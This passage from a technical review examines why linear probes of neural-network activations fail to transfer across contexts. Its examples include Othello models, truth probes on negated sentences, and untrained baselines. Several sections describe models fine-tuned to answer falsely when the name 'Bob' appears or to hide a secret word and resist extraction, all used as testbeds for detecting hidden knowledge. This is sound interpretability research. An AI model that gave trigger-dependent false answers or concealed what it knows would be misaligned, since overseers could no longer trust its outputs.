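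The network does not rely on the board alone to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, and on 1,000 late positions the errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

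The transfer test did not suggest the idea of "mine" and "yours" by itself. Nanda was studying a neuron in layer 5 that responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. This alternation led him to train separate probes for odd and even moves. Some of the network's attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. The neuron supplied a rival concept that had been missing from the list in the elimination argument, and the probes confirmed it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model when they choose the labels.

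Othello was an unusually easy case. The rules give the correct label for every square, so nobody has to judge how a concept applies. The context that reverses the direction has only two values and alternates with every move. Both of Nanda's probes were nearly perfect on their own moves, which ruled out a weak signal, and the inversion was almost complete. The network also has only one task, and its output shows immediately whether an edit to the board has worked. With ordinary text, researchers seldom know which feature of the context to split the data by.

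*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a method intended to avoid the weaknesses of probing and also found evidence that language models trained on Othello moves learn the board layout.

### Models that answer falsely for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a comparable test for truth. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a false rule if it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends on whether the second sentence contains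 a word such as "not" or "never".

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned to track either the correct answer or the model's output, since these always agree there. They differ on Bob's prompts when Alice and Bob disagree, so Mallen and colleagues tested the probe on Bob's prompts and scored it only on those questions. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the correct answer, and 0 means that it follows the model's output.

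In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the correct answer. In later layers, their behaviour on Bob's prompts was harder to predict. A probe trained on Bob's answers and tested on Alice's prompts did not follow the model's output either. The choice of layer therefore matters, and Mallen and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels from the new context. They measure the probe's AUROC at each layer on held-out data from its own context, subtract 0.5 from each score, and choose the earliest layer whose result is at least 95% of the highest.

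They summarise the results as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of activations, one for each possible answer to the question, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap there, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, given an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.87.

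Results varied a good deal between datasets. In the harder test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap for sentiment but only 40% for a set of science questions. The figure for capital cities was −103%, but it means little because the floor (0.89) and ceiling (0.93) were so close that a small change in AUROC changed the ratio greatly.

Missing information doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. So the final layer still encoded the correct answers when the model gave false ones, and a probe that failed to transfer must have used a direction that did not generalize well.

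It is less clear how far this result applies to models that learned to answer falsely in other ways. Mallen and colleagues planted a habit of answering rather than a concept of truth, and their fine-tuning made only small changes to the weights. The representation that the probes found may have survived from earlier training. For addition, keeping it is also useful, because Bob's rule requires working out the true sum first. That usefulness can't be the full explanation, because Bob's rule about negation words doesn't require knowing whether one sentence implies another, and the best method still recovered 86% of the gap on that dataset in the harder test.

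A probe can also transfer by chance. Mallen and colleagues drew probe weights at random and used Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Some of these probes separated true from false answers reasonably well on Bob's hard questions, while others matched Bob's answers instead. One successful transfer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the probe clearly outperforms random directions.

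### Features planted to distract a probe

Some probes learn without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, gives the model each question twice, once with each answer attached, and looks for a direction on which the two versions get opposite verdicts. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of "true" that the probe assigns to the two versions, training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

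The first term makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The hope is that the probe will find knowledge, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) shows that this hope has a logical gap. Let f be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0. If p₊ = f and p₋ = 1 − f, the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms are 0. The formula therefore gives the same value for "the first answer is correct" as for "the question mentions a banana".

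Farquhar and colleagues then planted such properties. In one experiment they added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", to film reviews. A probe meant to find their sentiment tended to sort them by the added word. In another, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe tended to sort the reviews by her opinion. They assigned the words and opinions at random, so neither was connected with the sentiment of the review, and they could score the same probe against both the sentiment and the added property to see which it had found. This is a crossed dataset, in which two factors vary independently so that a researcher can separate their effects.

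The banana experiment also suggests that the product terms in the two-factor model can occur in practice. Both versions of a question contain the same added word, so the word alone shifts their activations in the same way. A linear probe therefore needs a direction for the product of word and answer to give the two versions opposite verdicts that depend on the word. Nobody had trained the model to compute that product, so if it can appear for a word as irrelevant as "Banana", similar terms may well exist for negation or the wording of a prompt.

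*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) confirms that these probes tend to detect the most prominent feature, but finds a smaller effect for standard CCS than Farquhar and colleagues suggested. It proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately to remove prominent but irrelevant differences before training the probe.

CCS showed a similar weakness on the quirky models. When trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. When trained on Alice's and Bob's questions together, it recovered only 15%, even though this training data was closer to the test data. The difference between the two characters may have become prominent enough to interfere.

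### Five secret words

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, planted a concept more directly and tested transfer across many conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to keep a secret word, as in the party game Taboo. The word was "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". "Cooperative" models gave hints without saying the word, while "strict" models also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. The fine-tuning data were either all about the game or half ordinary conversation. They trained one model for each combination of word, behaviour and data mixture, 20 in all.

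Bersia and Gaintseva collected activations while the models responded to four kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked for a hint, some were meant to trick the model into revealing the word, and some told it to think about the word silently. For the fourth kind, the researchers supplied a neutral reply, such as "I understand", so that its text could not reveal the word. Two behaviours, two mixtures and four kinds of prompt make 16 conditions. The researchers trained a probe to identify the word in one condition and tested it in all the others, at four layers. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Many probes transferred well, which suggests that they did not rely only on features of one kind of prompt.

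The probes might still be recognising the fine-tuned model rather than the word. In a related test, probes trained and tested on the same kind of prompt identified the word with over 98% accuracy, even when the prompt was "What is 15 times 27?". Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the training and test examples came from the same 20 models, each of which may have its own "signature" in the activations.

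Some of the transfer results are open to the same objection. Each training condition has 15 others to test on. Three of these use the same five models with different prompts, so a signature would transfer along with the word. The real evidence comes from the other 12, which use models with a different fine-tuning. But the various "leaf" models were trained on overlapping sets of conversations, so the probe may still be detecting "fine-tuned on conversations about leaves" rather than "the secret word is leaf".

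A second test helps decide between these rival explanations. Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the original model's average activation from that of each fine-tuned model and passed the difference through the model's output layer, which turns activations into scores for words. An arbitrary signature would be unlikely to give a high score to the secret word, such as "leaf". When cooperative models gave hints, the secret word ranked high, so the probes probably had access to a representation with the right meaning. When strict models refused to reveal the word, and when models answered unrelated questions, the ranking was sometimes no better than with shuffled labels. In those conditions, a probe's success could still come from the model's signature.

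### Reading concepts from untrained networks

An untrained network provides the opposite check, because its weights are random and it has learned no concepts. A probe that succeeds on it therefore can't be evidence of a learned concept. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that probes on untrained networks can still be almost perfect.

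Each number in a random network's activation is some arbitrary function of the input. With enough of them, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function, including the one the probe is looking for. Under certain conditions, the average squared error of the best linear probe, summed over k quantities, is at most about

k K² R² / d

where d is the number of random features, K is a bound on their size, and R measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. Doubling the number of features halves the bound.

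Kutluozen and colleagues checked this in a simulation. They fed points on a square through a fixed set of random waves and then through a small network. They then trained linear probes to recover each point's two coordinates. Once an untrained network had about 100 features, the probes recovered the coordinates with R² close to 1, as they did for a trained network.

In Othello, however, linear probes on an untrained network labelled at most 37% of the squares correctly. This may be because a disc's colour depends on the moves in a complicated way, which makes R in the formula large, so 512 dimensions may be far too few. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same design therefore shows how much of a probe's success comes from the richness of the activations alone.

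### Transfer between two drawing styles

Kutluozen and colleagues tested whether transfer separates learned concepts from random features. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals, and drew every scene in two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. They trained probes on vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, to read the figures' positions in one style, then tested the probes on the other style.

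For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For an untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network's advantage was therefore nearly the same within a style (0.41, calculated before rounding) as across styles (0.42). But probes on the untrained network also transferred to some extent, presumably because a figure in the same place affects similar pixels in both styles.

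Other encoders gave less clear results. The table shows the correlation across styles in a second analysis, which read DINOv3 from a single summary vector and chose the probe's settings by cross-validation:

| Encoder | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

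An untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the trained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than its trained version. Kutluozen and colleagues treat the ResNet-50 comparison separately because they did not adjust the untrained network's default normalisation settings to the images. Even without that comparison, the CLIP result shows that moderate transfer can occur in a network that has learned nothing.

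The choice of score matters here too. The two styles produce activations on different scales, so the raw R² across styles for DINOv3 was −58.8, far worse than always predicting the average. After the researchers rescaled the probe's output using half of the target images, R² rose to 0.16 one way and 0.31 the other, so the probe's direction had partly transferred despite the low raw score.

### Three diagnostics and their limits

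Kutluozen and colleagues propose transfer as one of three tests for what they call a linear world model. This is a representation in which a chosen set of quantities z accounts, linearly, for most of the variation in the activations:

activation = Wz + μ + small remainder

The first of the other two tests, reverse predictivity, is the R² of a reversed probe, like the one Shen and colleagues used on wav2vec2. To see why it can disagree with an ordinary probe, suppose k independent quantities, each with variance 1, occupy k dimensions, and M other dimensions hold unrelated variation with variance s². A probe can read the quantities perfectly, but the reverse R² is only

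k / (k + s²M)

It is 0.02 when k = 2, M = 98 and s = 1. In the simulation, probes were nearly perfect on two trained networks and a random one. Reverse R² was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the random one.

If the quantities vary in r independent ways, the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the r most variable directions of the activations. For DINOv3 on the underwater scenes, the reverse R² was 0.21 and this ceiling was 0.61, so the positions explained about 35% of the variance they could have explained, compared with 5% in the untrained copy.

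The remaining test, spectral concentration, measures how closely the quantities line up with those r leading directions. It rescales the directions to equal variance, then averages the fraction of that variance that the quantities explain. An ideal linear world model would score about 1. DINOv3 scored 0.26 and its untrained copy scored 0.03, so training had clearly organised the activations around the figures' positions, but only partly.

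A high score doesn't establish that a network has learned a linear world model, although a low score rules one out. Kutluozen and colleagues found an example in 3D Shapes, a standard set of images that each show a single object against a plain background. An untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.67 on these images, compared with only 0.11 for the trained one. The raw pixels scored 0.84, because simple properties such as size and colour account for most of the differences between the images. A random network that stays close to its input can therefore pass the test without having learned anything.

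Passing the tests is necessary only for this strict kind of representation. The trained DINOv3 scored badly on reverse predictivity for 3D Shapes, yet linear probes recovered the properties of the objects with an R² of 0.96. A network may also get a low score because it encodes a quantity accurately but along a curve, or in a direction with little variance. In the larger DINOv3 models, probes did better even though the positions accounted for less of the variance. From the smallest model to the largest, the probe's R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A low score is therefore no reason to conclude that a network represents a different concept.

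## Other reasons a probe can fail to transfer

In the Othello network, a probe for "black" failed on white's turns because the network encoded a different concept. A probe can fail just as badly even when the network encodes the right concept along the same direction in every context. The possible causes affect the results differently, so a researcher can usually test for them.

### Mixtures and the XOR puzzle

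A probe can learn a mixture of the concept and anything that correlates with it in the training data. Marks and Tegmark balanced the countries in their city sentences to rule out one such correlation, but Samuel Marks later found a kind of mixture that balancing does not remove.

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Rohin Shah, who worked on the banana experiment, had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks doubted this and tried to refute it. He put "Alice:" before half of the city sentences and their negations and "Bob:" before the rest, then trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. A linear probe could read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'" almost perfectly, though the model has no apparent use for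 it. The same was true of every other XOR he tried.

In the two-factor model, the XOR of A and B is the product AB with its sign reversed. If the concept and the product have equal weights (c = a), the alignment α is 0. A difference-of-means probe trained in the first context then points along p + r, and in the second context it gives both classes the same average score. With a = 2 and noise of 1 in every direction, this probe misclassifies 0.2% of examples in the first context and 50% in the second. A probe along p, the direction both contexts share, would misclassify only 2% in each.

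This argument seems to imply more transfer failures than actually occur. A change of domain nearly always changes some feature that was constant in the training data, so if every XOR had the same weight as the concept, probes would hardly ever transfer. In Marks's own experiment, a truth probe trained on the "Alice:" sentences worked well on the "Bob:" sentences, though transfer from plain to negated sentences was worse.

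The usual reply is that XORs are weaker than the features that make them up. When Marks looked at the directions in which the activations varied most, "contains 'not'" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. If the XOR's strength c is a third of the feature's strength a, the alignment is 0.8, and the probe still mostly transfers.

Weak products can still add up. Suppose that ten features are constant in the training data and that the product of each with the concept has weight 0.3a. If j of the ten features change in the test data, the alignment becomes

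α = (1.9 − 0.18 j) / 1.9

which is 0.91 for one change, 0.53 for five and 0.05 for ten. This would fit a common observation, which Marks also mentions, that transfer gets gradually worse as the test data become less like the training data.

Some of the XORs a model represents may be useful. For example, an XOR with "contains 'not'" is a natural way to handle negation. Others may be unneeded side effects of how networks compute. The following example has four units with the inputs A + B, A − B, −A + B and −A − B. Each unit applies a ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

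| A | B | Inputs to the units | Outputs after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

Switching A from −1 to +1 adds (2, 2, −2, −2) to the inputs in both contexts, so α = 1. It adds (2, 0, −2, 0) to the outputs when B = +1 and (0, 2, 0, −2) when B = −1, so α = 0. A can still be read from the outputs along (1, 1, −1, −1) in both contexts, but a probe trained in only one context won't find that direction. The product AB can now be read along (1, −1, −1, 1), although nobody designed the units to compute it.

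Something similar may happen in the trained network studied in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), which learns to compute "A and B" for every pair of its inputs with a limited number of nonlinear units. Newgas has suggested that the circuitry for one such operation also makes the others, including XOR, linearly readable. Another proposal is that features interfere with one another. If two features depend on the same attention heads, the model may write A slightly differently when B is present, and a probe can read the XOR from any systematic difference.

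Marks shuffled the model's weights to test whether XORs appear by chance, and concluded that they do not. But another researcher found XORs in stacks of random nonlinear layers, provided the input contained redundant copies of the features.

The evidence also varies between models. In an attempted replication with product reviews, probes read "Alice" and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but the XOR of the two with at most 75%. This result is not evidence that the model represents the XOR, because a probe for the OR of the two would score 75%, since OR and XOR differ in only one of the four cases.

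A model with many features can't linearly represent every XOR of them. N features have about 2ᴺ XORs, including those of three or more features, and a theorem by Forster implies that reading them all linearly takes at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. For 25 features, that is 5,793 dimensions, more than the 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B.

Researchers can use a crossed dataset to test whether a probe has learned a mixture. If u₊ and u₋ are the concept's differences in the two contexts, half their sum is 2a p and half their difference is 2c r, so data from both contexts let researchers measure how strongly the model encodes each part. In Othello the sum is close to zero, so there is no shared direction to find. If the sum is large, a shared direction exists and the probe has missed it. Joint training can also recover that direction. Marks worries that this works only for contexts the researcher has thought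 of varying, and a language model represents a great many features.

Some of the shuffled model's probes also scored well below 50% on held-out sentences, an artefact that looks like inversion. Marks attributed this to the balanced countries. If a random split puts more true sentences about India in the training set, it leaves more false ones for the test set, and a probe that has learned "India means true" is then wrong more often than right. Keeping all the sentences about a country on the same side of the split prevents this.

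### A shifted mean

A new topic, language or prompt can shift every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but can put the cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose true sentences have an average score of 2 and false ones −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a new format adds 4 to every score, accuracy with a cut-off at 0 falls from 98% to 51%, because the probe classifies nearly every sentence as true. A high AUROC (here 0.998) with errors mostly in one class suggests that the mean score has shifted.

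Researchers can correct the shift by moving the cut-off, but the midpoint between the two classes is hard to find without labels. The average score of the new data equals the midpoint only if both classes are equally common. If 90% of the new sentences are true, the average is 1.6 above the midpoint, and a cut-off placed there misclassifies 34% of the true sentences.

The AUROC guards against a shift in scores only when the shift is the same for the whole test set. If half of the test sentences are questions and score 4 higher than the other half, the pooled AUROC is 0.87, although it is 0.998 within each half. Computing the AUROC separately for each format avoids this.

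*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a large comparison from 2024, mostly avoids cut-offs by checking whether a probe scores the correct answer to a question above the wrong one. A shift that affects both answers equally then cancels out. Two of its datasets had no such pairs, so for those it used the best cut-off for each probe. That can hide an inversion, because the best cut-off for a perfectly inverted probe puts every sentence in the same class and gets 50% accuracy.

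### A weak signal in the target data

If a model hasn't learned which country a small town is in, it can't represent whether a sentence about the town's location is true. The same may be true of familiar facts stated in a language the model handles poorly. No probe will do well on such data.

The diagonal score is the usual control. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015), a review of transfer tests on brain recordings, calls the score within a domain a "soft ceiling" for transfer between domains. The 2024 comparison of truth probes turns this into a ratio called recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%.

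This ratio makes bad probes look better than they are when the ceiling is low. If the best probe gets 60% of two-choice questions right, random guessing recovers 50/60, or 83%, of that ceiling. The comparison's author checked the ceilings and found them sensible, which makes a serious distortion less likely. For the quirky models, Mallen and colleagues used a measure that avoids the problem by subtracting a floor from both scores.

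Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, calculate how much transfer to expect if two contexts share exactly the same direction. They measure the signal in each context by the squared distance between the class averages, scaled by the noise and estimated on separate data so that noise doesn't inflate it. For transfer, they multiply the difference vectors of the two contexts:

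transfer = u₁ · u₂ = α ‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖

If the directions are identical, α = 1 and the transfer equals the geometric mean of the two signals, √(‖u₁‖² ‖u₂‖²). For signals of 9 and 1, the expected transfer is therefore 3. An older rule used the smaller signal, 1, as the benchmark, so an observed transfer of 2 would pass easily even though the alignment is only 0.67.

Sandhaeger and Siegel applied this benchmark to magnetic recordings of brain activity in 19 people who watched dot patterns of high or low contrast. They tested whether the activity that distinguished the contrasts was the same for patterns on the left and on the right. Transfer was positive but far below the benchmark at first, and later rose close to it. Without the benchmark, the early result might have looked like evidence of a shared representation.

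The benchmark doesn't work for accuracies, because they level off near 100%. If the signal is very strong (‖u‖/2σ = 4), a probe with an alignment of only 0.5 still misclassifies only 2% of examples. High scores can therefore hide differences in direction, including differences between languages.

A probe trained on the target data can also give the wrong ceiling. The ceiling will be too low if there are too few examples, and too high if the dataset has a shortcut, for example if most of the true sentences in a set about lakes mention Finland. A useful second check is to ask the model to label the same examples. If its answers are no better than guessing, a high ceiling probably comes from a shortcut.

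### The choice of probe and reading site

Transfer between the same two datasets can depend on the kind of probe. The 2024 comparison trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested them on all the datasets. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%, while probes on the early layers did poorly. The best probe, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21 trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries, averaged 92.8%.

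Most methods performed similarly, but linear discriminant analysis (LDA) was clearly worse. LDA corrects the difference of means for the noise in the training data:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The correction improved scores on the training domain and harmed transfer, and Marks reported the same pattern in his own experiments. The comparison leaves the reason open, but one likely explanation is that the correction fits the noise of a single domain.

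The "cat" and "happy" example shows how this could happen. The weights (1, −0.75) work well because "happy" shifts the activation by (0.6, 0.8), which adds nothing to the score. If "happy" shifts it by (0.6, −0.8) in another domain, it adds 1.2 to the score, more than "cat" itself adds. With the uncorrected weights (1, 0), it would add only 0.6. Estimating Σ is also difficult, since each probe had only 400 training questions for a matrix with 5,120 rows.

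Transfer also depended on the training data. The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers and clustered by paper in the transfer results. Each paper had its own prompt format. For example, one used bare statements, while another ended every prompt with "The probability of the answer being plausible is". Some probes may therefore have fitted the token that determines whether the text is true in each format. The best training set was sentences that joined two claims about cities with "and", but the comparison could not explain why.

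One failed transfer with one kind of probe is therefore weak evidence about which concept a model represents. Repeating the test with several methods, layers and token positions gives stronger evidence. If someone tries hundreds of combinations, though, some will transfer well by luck, so the final score should come from data that wasn't used to choose among them. The 2024 comparison, for example, chose its best probe on validation data and reported that probe's score on a separate test set.

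Transfer can also depend on the computation just before the point where researchers read the activations. Yang and colleagues found that common nonlinear steps tend to reduce alignment, and the four-unit example is an extreme case of this. The effect is weaker in transformers because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the earlier, better-aligned content remains.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect in DINOv3 with 4,000 images of red and blue cubes and spheres. For each of the 24 layers, they replaced the nonlinearity in that layer's MLP with the identity function, then compared the cube–sphere direction in red images with the one in blue images. Alignment improved or stayed the same in every layer. In the Gemma 4 test described earlier, average alignment rose only from 0.207 to 0.242, and average probe accuracy from 94.4% to 95.3%. Only the probe for French and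 Spanish got worse, falling from 85.0% to 83.8%.

An alignment of 0.207 looks too low for probes that are 94% accurate, but it is compatible with a direction that the word pairs share. Yang and colleagues calculated it here as the average cosine between the differences for single word pairs, such as "water" minus "agua" and "bread" minus "pan". These differences also contain features specific to the individual words. If those features are independent across pairs, averaging over 40 pairs removes most of them, and the cosine between two such averages would be about 0.91.

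The gains are too small to explain a complete failure to transfer. But the experiment removed only one nonlinearity at a time, and product terms from earlier layers would have remained in the activations.

### Transfer in only one direction

Sometimes a probe trained on dataset 1 works on dataset 2, but one trained on dataset 2 fails on dataset 1. Neuroscientists have debated such asymmetries for years. In one study that Kaplan and colleagues review, people either performed or imagined one of two hand actions. A classifier trained on the imagined actions could identify the real ones, but one trained on the real actions failed on the imagined ones.

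A 2009 study by Eger and colleagues found that classifiers for number transferred from digits to groups of dots, but not from dots to digits. The researchers took this asymmetry as support for a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to the number of dots also respond to digits. Training on digits would then pick out the neurons that respond to both.

van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed that noise alone can produce the same pattern. They simulated two brain scans with identical underlying responses and different amounts of noise. Classifiers transferred better from the noisy scan to the clean one than the other way round, by more than ten percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratios were about 0.05 and above 0.4.

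Yang and colleagues' formula helps explain this. Suppose a probe trained on noisy data finds the shared direction only roughly, with a cosine of 0.5, and a probe trained on clean data finds it exactly. The rough probe misclassifies 16% of the clean data (‖u‖/2σ = 2). The exact probe misclassifies 40% of the noisy data (‖u‖/2σ = 0.25), and no other direction would do better if the noise is equal in all directions. van den Hurk and Op de Beeck add that clean data leave a wide gap between the classes. Boundaries at many angles fit through that gap, and the one the classifier learns may work badly on noisy data.

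The same simulations support Eger and colleagues' explanation in principle. When the informative parts of one scan were a small subset of those in the other, transfer was better from the smaller set to the larger, even with equal noise. But one can infer a subset from an asymmetry only after checking that the noise is similar. For example, *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* uses asymmetric transfer to test the theory that seen images evoke the same brain activity as unseen ones, plus further activity. The theory predicts better transfer from unseen to seen images than the reverse. But the study also found that the brain codes seen images more reliably, and a difference in noise would predict the same asymmetry.

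Noise doesn't obviously explain every case. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study of native Portuguese speakers who had learned English late. Classifiers for the names of objects did slightly better when trained on Portuguese and tested on English than the reverse. If the native language produces the clearer signal, the simulations predict the opposite.

A difference between the true concept directions can't by itself make transfer asymmetric, because the cosine between u₁ and u₂ is the same in both orders. But transfer can be asymmetric when one dataset is more varied than the other. In the earlier example with a = 1 and c = 2, the probe trained on plain sentences would misclassify 46% of an equal mixture of plain and negated sentences, while a probe trained on the mixture would misclassify only 16% of plain sentences. This asymmetry reveals a product term that can't be detected from the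 plain data alone.

In language models, noise could make a probe trained in a language the model handles poorly do better on English than an English probe does in that language, even if both languages share one direction. This explanation would be more likely if probes trained and tested in that language score lower than probes trained and tested in English.

Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting transfer in both directions to prevent cherry-picking. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck agree, but would base the conclusion about a shared representation on the direction with better transfer. This is reasonable for testing whether the datasets share any information, as long as the significance test accounts for trying both directions. But good transfer in one direction doesn't show that the two representations are the same. A symmetric measure, such as α or Sandhaeger and Siegel's transfer measure,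 is better suited to testing that.

### Controls for each cause

Several of these causes can operate at once. The controls take little work compared with building a new dataset, and if transfer still fails after all the controls, a difference in concept becomes a much better explanation.

| Cause | Trace in the results | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a mixture | A probe trained on the target data does well, and the failure follows one changed feature | Cross the concept with that feature and estimate the shared and product directions separately |
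| The mean shifted | Accuracy is near 50% with nearly all predictions in one class, but the AUROC is high | Use the AUROC within each format, or reset the cut-off |
| The target signal is weak | A probe trained on the target data also does badly, and the model answers poorly | Compare transfer with the target's own ceiling, after subtracting chance |
| The result depends on the method or reading site | The outcome changes with the type of probe, layer or token position | Repeat with several methods and sites, and score the chosen one on fresh data |
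| The datasets differ in noise or variety | Transfer works in one direction only | Report both directions, match noise and variety, and use a symmetric measure |

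## Truth probes and negated sentences

Negated sentences are the best-documented case in which truth probes fail to transfer. Since 2023, researchers have offered three explanations: the probes detected something other than truth, they mixed truth with a second feature, or they read layers where the model had not yet computed whether the sentence was true.

### Classifiers that worked on new topics

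In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a language model needs some record of whether the text so far is true, because this affects what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception. They therefore expected that a classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a statement is true.

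They collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took the facts from tables and made false sentences by copying an entry from the wrong row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could learn more than a single direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

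At the best layer, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, gave only 54%. The classifier's scores also didn't simply follow the probability of the text. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62.

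Two of the sentences in that comparison were negated: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". The classifier correctly rejected both, but a classifier that rejected every negated sentence would have done just as well on them.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. With the cut-off at 0.5, the layer 28 classifier got 64% right and tended to label sentences as true. Raising the cut-off to 0.88 increased the accuracy to 71%, so part of the error came from a shift in the scores.

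### The first negation test

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these classifiers for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company sentences, for example turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. The table gives the accuracy on scientific facts.

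| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

For the last column, they trained the classifiers on every affirmative dataset, including the scientific facts themselves, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. The results for companies were similar but less extreme. The classifiers scored 43–56% on negated sentences at first and 57–63% after the extra training.

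Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that only correlates with truth in the training data. One candidate they proposed was "true and contains no negation". This can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier for that feature would reject every negated sentence and get about 50% right. The accuracy of 37% suggests that the classifiers partly inverted the labels of negated sentences, which fits a feature such as "the words in this sentence belong together".

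The weak effect of the extra training may also partly reflect how few negated sentences were added. The affirmative datasets contained about 16,000 sentences, so the 550 negated ones made up only about 3% of the training data. In the two-factor model, adding them would reduce the product term in a difference of means by about 7%. A nonlinear classifier could in principle have learned to reverse its output after "not", but 550 sentences on one topic may have been too few for that.

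They found a different problem with CCS, the method that learns without labels. They gave it pairs made of a sentence and its negation, and its accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. This satisfies both terms of the CCS formula, just as the word "Banana" did. They had normalised each group's activations to hide the grammatical difference, but this didn't work.

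They conclude that the probes had not found a representation of truth, not that the model lacks one. They argue that tracking truth could well help a model predict text, and that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

### Truth and likely text

One obvious rival to truth is "likely text", since models learn to predict text and true sentences are often more predictable. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely the two agree, using the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to each sentence:

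| Dataset | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| City sentences | 0.85 |
| Negated city sentences | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

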